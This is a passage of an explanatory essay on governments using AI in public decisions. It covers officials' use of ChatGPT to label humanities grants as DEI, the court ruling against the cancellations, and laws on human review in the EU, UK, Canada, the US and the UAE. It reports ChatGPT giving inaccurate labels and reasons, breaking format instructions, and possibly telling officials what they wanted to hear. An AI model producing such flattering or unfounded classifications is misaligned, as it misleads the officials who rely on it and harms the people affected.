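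Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the organisations that sued, reports in its index of the court exhibits that he submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT. With each one, he asked: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters (about 20 words). Fox gave it no definition of DEI and testified that he was unsure how it understood the term. The descriptions were short summaries from NEH's spreadsheet, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications, the experts' reviews or the projects' websites.

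ChatGPT did not reliably follow even the instructions about format. One answer, on a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, ran to nearly 180 characters and used the words "this description", which the prompt prohibited, according to ACLS. These lapses did no harm in themselves, but they suggest that nobody was checking the output very closely.

The officials combined the results with the staff's ratings in spreadsheets that had a yes-or-no column for DEI and a "DEI Rationale" column for ChatGPT's explanations. According to ACLS, if staff had flagged a grant as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology, Fox marked it as involving DEI, whether they had rated the connection weak or strong. ChatGPT classified the following three grants, among others, as DEI.

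| Recipient or project | What the grant was for | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Historic Albany Foundation | Restoring Albany's oldest surviving building from the Dutch colonial period | The project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| Boston Symphony Orchestra | Digitising fragile recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
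| *In the Shadow of the Holocaust* | An anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union | The project explored Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust, and themes of memory and resilience |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please the user. That is possible, but the prompt didn't mention cancelling anything, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. The words "at all" in the prompt may be enough to explain the yes answers, because almost any humanities project has something to do with a group of people and its culture. Rerunning the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and without "at all" would show how much the wording mattered.

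The officials marked 1,057 grants as DEI, but they listed about 1,477 for cancellation and spared only about 40, mostly archives such as the papers of George Washington. They apparently listed the roughly 400 grants without the DEI label because NEH had awarded them under Biden. McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be "a clean slate" as far as possible. So for most of the grants, ChatGPT provided a reason to cancel but probably did not determine whether the grant survived.

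McDonald tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that cancelling a project was unjustified if the spreadsheet's own explanation showed no connection with DEI. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before, Fox had told him that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to make him move faster.

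Between 1 and 3 April, DOGE staff ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. They wrote the notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside NEH. One version told recipients that their grants broke unspecified terms of the grant agreement and no longer met the agency's needs and priorities. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a recipient had no way of knowing to object that a colonial house has nothing to do with DEI.

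Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had won $60,000 for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. She says NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. The cancellation notice came four weeks before the grant was due to start.

### Three grounds for the ruling

ACLS sued with two other scholarly associations, and the Authors Guild brought a second case with seven grant recipients. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or showed how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. After McMahon ordered a fuller disclosure, the government produced about 3,700 more. She had earlier found that neither group was likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority, but after seeing the new documents, she ruled for them on that point too.

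McMahon's first ground was viewpoint discrimination, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government can choose its own message, and Congress can decline to pay for particular activities. But NEH grants pay for what private scholars and institutions want to say, and officials can't withdraw such a grant because they dislike the view they think it expresses. Many of the labels were wrong, but that made no difference, because what counts is the officials' reason for cancelling. The Albany restoration probably expressed no view about DEI, but officials cancelled its grant because they had classed it as DEI. McMahon also held that cancelling grants because of their association with the Biden administration violated the First Amendment.

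The second ground was equal protection, which limits the government's power to treat people differently by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. ChatGPT marked a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans as DEI because the series would recognise their contributions. It marked a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war as not DEI, and the reason given was that the project focused on veterans. When a lawyer asked Fox why a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, he replied that it was "focused on a singular race". The government needs an exceptionally strong justification to use race this way, and McMahon found that it did not have even an ordinary one.

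This ground may be the most open to challenge. The government argued that it had not classified anyone by a protected characteristic, and the labels did describe the projects' subjects, not the grant recipients. For example, a white historian could lose a grant for studying Black history. Fox's testimony makes the government's argument hard to sustain on these facts, but another court might want a fuller explanation of how classifying topics amounts to classifying people.

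The third ground was that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave power over NEH's grants to its chair, and a president can't transfer that power by executive order. Trump did not claim to do so in his orders, in which he told agency heads to act in consultation with DOGE. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was purely advisory. McDonald testified that he was the "final decider", but he could not explain why some grants were on the list to keep and others were not, and he wrote in an email that the decision was DOGE's.

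All three grounds would apply even if no one had used ChatGPT. Fox would have lacked the authority to cancel the grants even if he had carefully read every application himself, and cancelling grants for their viewpoint would have violated the First Amendment if McDonald had made every choice. McMahon treats the NEH staff's own ratings as part of the same unconstitutional process.

More broadly, the government argued that an elected administration may change what it funds. It said that the cancellations carried out the president's orders, rewarded merit, ended preferential treatment and reduced waste. People who voted for a president opposed to DEI could reasonably expect federal grants to change. But the officials never compared the merit of any projects, and NEH's statute, written by Congress, favoured some of the subjects they treated as grounds for cancellation. McMahon accepts that a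 new administration can set different priorities for future grants within the limits of that statute.

### Whether the choices were ChatGPT's

The government's lawyers also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon answered that Fox had selected the tool, written the question and set the criterion, which made ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She compared this to a lawyer blaming an AI system for invented cases in a brief, an excuse courts do not accept.

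Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but he had pasted the explanations into his spreadsheets word for word. Neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI. McMahon found no evidence of "any meaningful review" of whether the explanations made sense. She concluded that when a government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own classifications under the Constitution.

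The lack of review weakened the government's position, but it was not the only reason the government was responsible. If Fox had studied each answer and agreed with it, the classification would have been even more obviously his. He defended several of the classifications under oath, including the label on a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Review would have helped the government only if it had shown that officials chose which grants to cancel for some other, lawful reason.

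Proper review might still have saved many projects. When lawyers showed McDonald some of the explanations, he agreed that they were inadequate or made no sense. He knew enough about the humanities to see this, but nobody had told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He was also under pressure to act within days, and the two men who controlled the list could ignore him.

The case would be harder if an agency gave a model a neutral instruction and got discriminatory results that no official wanted, much as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. On McMahon's reasoning, the agency could not disown the results once it had acted on them. It is less clear whether they would violate the Constitution, because her equal protection ruling rests on explicit classifications that officials applied and defended. She notes that Fox did nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race, but does not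 say how much an agency must do to prevent it.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

The ruling does not forbid federal agencies from using LLMs, even for decisions about grants, and it sets no minimum standard for accuracy or human review. The order stops the government from enforcing these cancellations or ending the same grants again on substantially similar grounds. NEH may still cancel a grant for a lawful reason specific to that grant.

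McMahon also did not decide the claim that bore most directly on whether this way of using ChatGPT was itself unlawful. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual test for whether an American agency has reasoned properly. She left the claim open because winning it would have given the plaintiffs nothing more, and because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether an agency's decisions would stand if it used an LLM just as carelessly but had legal authority and a criterion unrelated to viewpoint or race.

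The order also does not require the government to pay anyone immediately. Recipients who want to enforce a right to payment may have to bring a separate case in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. The ruling also came too late to restore some recipients' plans. Kadetsky's grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the ruling.

WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling that it was unclear whether the government planned to appeal. Its most promising argument may be that the case belonged in a different court, an argument unrelated to AI. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some lawsuits over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. In the second, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote decided the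 outcome, thought the lower court probably lacked the power to hear the challenge to the cancellations themselves. McMahon distinguished those cases because the claims before her came from the Constitution and the limits on DOGE's power, and did not depend on any contract. Her distinction is reasonable, but a higher court could disagree.

The Supreme Court has since let a similar ruling stand by declining to hear the government's appeal, CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports. The case concerned grants to University of California researchers from NEH and the National Science Foundation. According to the university's lawyers, the agencies searched applications for terms such as "diversity", "climate change" and "gender ideology", then cancelled grants that used them. In June 2025 a district judge ordered the government to restore the grants while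 the case continued. An appeals court upheld her order in May 2026, finding that the cancellations had probably violated the First Amendment. The government said about $59 million remained unpaid on the grants.

The refusal gives McMahon's ruling limited support. The Supreme Court does not endorse a lower court's decision by declining to hear the case, and this decision was only preliminary. But the case suggests that officials can get into the same legal trouble with a word search as with an LLM, because the problem in both is the reason for cancelling.

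A word search is a cruder way to sort grants than ChatGPT. A search for "diversity" would also match a study of beetle diversity. But anyone checking the result could see which word caused the match and dismiss it in seconds. ChatGPT's explanation for the Boston Pops recordings is no better a reason than a matched word, but it is a complete sentence that reads like a person's considered judgement, which may have made ChatGPT's mistakes easier to accept.

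### Which tasks the officials delegated

Fox's prompt left ChatGPT to interpret the criterion, judge each grant against it, and write the reason. Interpreting the criterion mattered most because DEI, like "need" in the repair fund, means little until someone decides what counts, and ChatGPT might have interpreted it differently from one description to the next. The term can refer to a hiring policy, a political outlook or any mention of a minority, and the officials treated all of these alike in their lists.

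ChatGPT could answer only yes or no when judging the grants, so it could not indicate that a connection was slight or that a short summary contained too little information. A whaling museum that wanted to make an exhibition "inclusive" got the same yes as a project about civil rights. About 70 per cent of all grants on the cancel and keep lists combined got a yes, so the label separated them poorly.

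ChatGPT's reasons were of little use for making the decisions or explaining them. Fox's prompt required the verdict before the explanation. An LLM produces its text in order, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict unless the version he used worked through the question before replying. The explanations stayed in the officials' spreadsheets, and recipients got a form letter that gave different reasons. NEH therefore had a written reason for each of more than a thousand cancellations, but no statement of reasons that a recipient could have answered.

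A better model would probably have fixed the more absurd labels, such as those on the Albany house and the concert recordings, but it would not have made the process lawful. A perfectly accurate model would have picked out exactly the grants that expressed the view the officials disliked, and cancelling those is the clearest form of viewpoint discrimination.

### What an acceptable use might have looked like

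McMahon does not describe an acceptable procedure, but the faults she found suggest that one would have to start from a lawful criterion. For example, federal rules allow an agency to end a grant when the recipient breaks its terms, so NEH could look for recipients who were not doing the work they had promised. The same model could help find them.

1. The chair, after consulting the Council, writes down what counts as a failure. It might be that a recipient has produced none of the promised work by the halfway point and has not agreed a delay with NEH.
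2. The LLM reads the full application and the progress reports. It lists what the recipient promised and what the reports show, with page references, and it can answer "unclear".
3. Staff who know the subject judge a sample of grants without seeing the LLM's answers. The sample includes grants that it did not flag, so that NEH can measure what it misses.
4. A member of staff reads the whole file for every flagged grant, and the recipient has a chance to reply.
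5. The chair decides, and signs a letter that gives the facts about that particular grant. NEH keeps the prompt, the version of the model and all its answers.

The LLM would then gather evidence, while people would interpret the criterion, judge the difficult files and give the reasons. The page references would let a reviewer check each point quickly, as linked claims do in a consultation summary.

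This need not take much longer. Ten people could read all 1,162 files in about three weeks at an hour per file. DOGE took as long to get from its first meeting with NEH's leaders to the main batch of notices, and Trump's order of February 2025 allowed 30 days for such reviews. Even if the reading took three times as long, the delay would be short compared with the 13 months that recipients waited for a ruling.

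Some uses would need far fewer precautions. An administration that wanted to fund more research on the American Revolution could ask an LLM to list NEH's current grants on the subject before inviting new applications. If the list left out a relevant archive or wrongly included the Dutch house in Albany, staff could correct it later, and nobody would have lost a grant.

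## What the law reserves for humans

McMahon's ruling on the humanities grants set no minimum standard for human review. Other laws do address when a person must take part in a decision, but their requirements differ. Suppose, in an extreme version of the repair fund, that a predictive model ranks all 500 households and an official with the power to change the list signs it after ten seconds. Whether the city may then award the repairs depends a good deal on the country.

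### When a decision counts as automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

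A city would probably need the exception for decisions authorised by law. A repair grant isn't a contract in the usual sense, and according to the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory text before its articles), consent is unlikely to be freely given when a public authority asks for it.

The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. It concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but not which factors it used or how much each one counted. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases, so the CJEU held that producing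 the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU reasoned partly that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. This reasoning applies well to a city that buys scores from a supplier, but less well to a city that runs its own model, because the same body then holds the score and makes the award. The judgment therefore doesn't settle what happens when officials follow their own city's score.

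The decision the official signed in ten seconds would probably still fall under Article 22. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The official has that authority but can't have used it in so little time.

The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so the city must comply even if no household objects. A law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people reach a human, give their side and challenge the result.

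It is harder to say when ordinary review becomes too weak. If officials read every file and change five of the 500 results, they have followed the model 99 per cent of the time. That resembles the banks' behaviour in SCHUFA, but careful officials with a very good model could produce the same figure. The city could tell the difference by planting errors and counting how many the officials catch. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a person formally controls.

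Article 22 also protects only individuals. NICE's recommendation on a lung drug and a vote on which playground to build both allocate public money, but neither is a decision about a particular person based on their data. The article therefore does not cover many of the decisions in which AI might prepare the evidence.

### What a refused household can find out

The GDPR gives people subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a judgment on what that phrase means. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested her credit was very good.

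The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation well enough to challenge the result, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the outcome.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive more, including the formula, the value given to each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list would have let her check whether the explanation was true. The CJEU held that if an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret, the company must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. A country can't simply exempt trade secrets, so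 a supplier could not keep its method secret from everyone, as Idaho tried to do with its method for setting care budgets.

The city could use the repair fund's formula to meet this standard in a short letter. If the cut-off was 55 points, the city could tell the family on Mill Street how damage, hardship and waiting time produced their score of 54, and that one more year of waiting would have been enough. If an LLM had ranked the households, the city might be unable to write such a letter honestly, because the explanation must describe how the ranking was actually made.

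The judgment doesn't require the city to defend its rule. The family would learn that they missed out on the repair because of waiting time, but not why a year of waiting is worth two points.

### Benefit systems under the EU's AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, so a city whose staff properly reviewed every file might not have to give one. The EU's AI Act also covers some decisions that people make with AI's help. Most of its duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, these include using AI to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential public assistance, and to grant or deny it.

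*Recital 58* of the Act gives the reasons. People who apply for such help usually depend on it and are in a weak position relative to the authority, and a decision can affect their livelihood and their rights, including the right to an effective remedy. The recital mentions housing assistance, so a repair fund for poor households would probably count, though a grant for anyone who wants better windows might not.

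Some supporting tasks fall outside the high-risk category. The European Commission's examples are a tool that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable services and pre-fill applications, and one that only determines which office should assess a case. But the tool that Los Angeles policymakers most wanted, which would identify the homes a client qualified for, might well be high-risk in the EU because it would evaluate eligibility.

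The Act leaves a larger gap for simple software, because its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered the Arkansas formula or Robodebt, although both did more harm than many predictive models. It also would not cover a city that ranked households with the repair fund's formula. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, since it covers automated processing of any kind.

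For systems that do count as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what human oversight requires. The system must let the people assigned to oversee it:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, such as recognising a face, but no such rule applies to refusing someone housing aid. The article also doesn't require evidence that the people overseeing a system catch its mistakes, which Green would require. A supplier could provide a clear screen and a stop button, and the city could still give one official an afternoon to check 500 files.

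The city has two further duties. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, how they might be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the city will do if something goes wrong. Under Article 86, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the AI played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies even when a person made the decision, so the city couldn't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

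None of these rules is in full force yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.

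Systems already in use on that date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, a date that McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* also gives. A city that installed its model in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years before these duties applied.

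### Canada's levels of impact

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, whether a person must be involved depends on how much harm a decision could do. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers determine an impact level from I to IV. Effects range from slight, brief and easy to reverse at level I to very serious and permanent at level IV.

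At levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points and a person must make the final decision. The department must also publish the results of its assessment.

This is a sensible way to use limited staff time. If software wrongly rejects an application for a fishing permit, the applicant can usually get one a week later, but if it wrongly rejects a request for a roof repair before winter, the family may have to move out. A city that copied the directive could automate decisions on fishing permits and have staff decide on roof repairs.

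The questionnaire gives the system a percentage score, and level III starts just above 50 per cent. A department that takes enough precautions, such as consulting experts and testing its data, gets a 15 per cent reduction. A system that scored 56 per cent could drop below 50 and no longer need a human to make the final decision. The precautions may well make the system safer, but a wrongful refusal would harm the family just as much.

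The directive also measures the effect of a single decision better than that of many. Refusing one person $200 looks minor, but a fault that repeats the refusal 100,000 times withholds $20 million from people who may all be poor. Robodebt claimed only about A$4,000 per person on average, but from hundreds of thousands of people.

### The UK's change and American state laws

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it was made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

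The bigger change affects decisions that fail this test. In the EU, the city needs an exception before it can automate an important decision, while in the UK it can generally go ahead if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, reach a human and contest it. The UK's old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. They would probably apply to the repair fund if it counted disability as hardship.

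The UK's approach is quicker for the city and may be quicker for households too. But it relies on people challenging refusals, and those with the least time and confidence are often the least likely to do so. In Arkansas, ordinary appeals never exposed the formula's faults.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. Spatola cites a brief from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, on the frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. These frameworks use a mix of AI system inventories, impact assessments, central oversight bodies and human review requirements. Montana's 2025 law, which covers state and local government, requires a human in a responsible position to review certain AI decisions and recommendations.

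Spatola thinks such laws are progress but risk treating a person's presence as if it were judgement. He would have agencies test whether staff can still detect a model's failures after long use, and monitor whether staff come to rely on it too much. A state could add these checks to its reviews without first deciding how many minutes a proper review should take.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

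In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that within two years it would run half of its government services on agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. The government described AI as an "executive partner" that "analyzes, decides, executes, and improves in real time", and gave "people come first" as its guiding principle. It would evaluate ministries partly by their "speed of adoption". These quotations come from a critical article by Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, who say the AI would work without human intervention.

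Speed benefits people waiting for money or a permit. In the study of British and American attitudes to benefit decisions, people were willing to accept some extra wrongful refusals in return for a faster answer. A government could reasonably see slow services as a failure to put people first.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, that a long chain of automated steps makes its cause hard to trace, and that citizens then have to prove the government wrong. They imagine a mother whose childcare benefit stops after an AI agent flags her bank activity. Her appeal passes from one automated system to another while her rent falls due.

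The Arkansas and Robodebt cases show what happens when people can't get a wrong result corrected. But both systems used fixed rules, so they provide little evidence about whether a modern AI agent would make more mistakes than a clerk. According to the article, a federal court called the Arkansas system "wildly irrational", which is hard to reconcile with the short federal judgment that ruled partly for the state.

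A simpler objection is that half is the wrong target. If the target counts services, automating parking permits counts as much as automating pensions, and a ministry falling behind has a reason to automate whatever is easiest. Canada's directive starts from the harm a decision could do, which then determines how many services are automated. The Emirates could combine the two approaches by applying their target only to services where mistakes are minor and easily reversed.

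A government might also let AI approve applications but send every refusal to a person. This could work well for a benefit given to everyone who qualifies. But with the repair fund, as with AllotNet's queue, the money would be gone before a reviewer reached the refusals.

### The ten-second signature under each rule

These rules differ in how they treat the ranked list, even though the model and the official are the same. The table covers the case where the fund makes awards to individual households and the rules apply to whoever runs it. Canada's directive, for example, would not apply to a fund run by a city.

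| Rule | Is ten seconds enough to make it a human decision? | Could the awards go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | Only under an exception, most likely a law with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The Act doesn't turn on this | Yes, but only with effective oversight, which ten seconds would not show |
| Canada's directive | Doubtful | Yes at levels I and II; at III and IV a person must really decide |
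| UK rules since the 2025 Act | Probably not | Generally yes, with safeguards and tighter limits on sensitive data |
| Montana's law | It is hard to call this a review | Probably not, if the awards are among the decisions covered |
| UAE plan, as its critics describe it | No signature needed | Yes, if the service is in the automated half |

A court might disagree with some of these readings of the rules. Other laws would also matter, such as those on discrimination and on who may spend the city's money.

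A real review need not take very long. At ten minutes a file, one official could read all 500 applications in about 83 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Checking only the 50 households on each side of the cut-off would take about 17 hours, but it would miss a family that a serious data error had put in 450th place. The city could also check a random sample from the rest of the list to estimate how often such errors occur.

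### Control through objectives and design

Even two weeks of careful reading would not affect some of the most important choices. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that officials review outputs too late, because earlier choices about objectives, data and trade-offs have already determined most of the result. He calls the belief that review preserves accountability the "oversight fallacy".

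His main example is an imaginary city that lets one AI system coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets, and then lets it set its own intermediate goals. Investment gradually moves to neighbourhoods that already do well, while police go where past incidents were recorded, which leads them to record more there. No single decision is clearly wrong, so a reviewer looking at decisions one at a time would find nothing to correct.

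A repair-fund model trained on emergency call-outs would have the same problem. An official could confirm that every prediction matched the records and still miss the families who never call.

Santoro would therefore have governments decide, before a system runs, what it may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act without a person, and when someone must review or stop it. For the repair fund, the council might forbid ranking by call-outs alone, exclude postcodes from the data, require a person to decide any case with missing records, and suspend the model if its predictions became less accurate. He also separates administrative errors from political ones. Engineers can correct an administrative error such as poor calibration, but elected officials need to answer for a political one, such as failing to decide how much fairness between districts should count against efficiency.

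He is right about where much of the control lies, but he probably underrates the people at the end of the process. He includes Allegheny County's tool among systems that act as delegated authority, yet staff there prevented most of the racial disparity that the score alone would have produced. Limits set in advance also won't fit every case, such as a house with two families. The staff who handle the exceptions may be the first to see that an objective is wrong, so a city needs a way for them to get it changed.

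The laws do cover some of these early choices. The impact assessments under the AI Act and in Canada both come before a system's first use, but they focus mainly on what harm the system might do and how to reduce it. A city could complete either one thoroughly without having to explain to residents why damage counts for five points and hardship for three.

### What public registers show

Residents can't question a system's objectives if they don't know it exists. Some governments therefore publish registers of the algorithms they use. Under the AI Act, suppliers will have to register high-risk systems in an EU database. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that they must also register a system if its use is on the Act's high-risk list but they decide it is exempt from the high-risk rules. The European Commission had tried to drop that requirement. Without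 it, outsiders might never learn of an exemption they could dispute.

DSIT's record for Consult, the tool that sorts consultation responses, shows how informative a good entry can be. It names the model, describes each step and gives test results, including one where a human did better. It also mentions unresolved legal concerns about whether officials can use AI and still ensure that every response is properly read and considered.

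The same entry shows how quickly a register can go out of date. It dates from May 2025 and describes Consult as an early tool with a few test users, so it doesn't mention the 50,000 responses Consult sorted for the water review. It also states that there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. That is true, but someone whose argument was left out of the summary has still lost something, and the entry gives them no single place to complain.

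Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register is more misleading, because someone who read only the entry would think the city had abandoned a fairer and more accurate system. The entry still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. It marks the model as out of use but leaves out the pilot's results and why the city stopped. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman ended the project over bias.

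According to the entry, staff would also receive training and written instructions to prevent automation bias. These plans don't show whether staff ever rejected a flag. Registers would be more useful if they had to include results: how often reviewers changed the output, how error rates differed between groups, how many people appealed and won, and why a system ended. An agency that checks its own system should already have most of these figures, so a blank would show that the agency isn't checking.

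Even a complete register would miss some uses of AI, because it lists only systems that an agency has formally adopted. The officials who cancelled the humanities grants used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, to choose which ones to end. A register might have listed it only as a writing aid. To catch such uses, an agency would have to note in each decision file how AI was used and tell the person affected.
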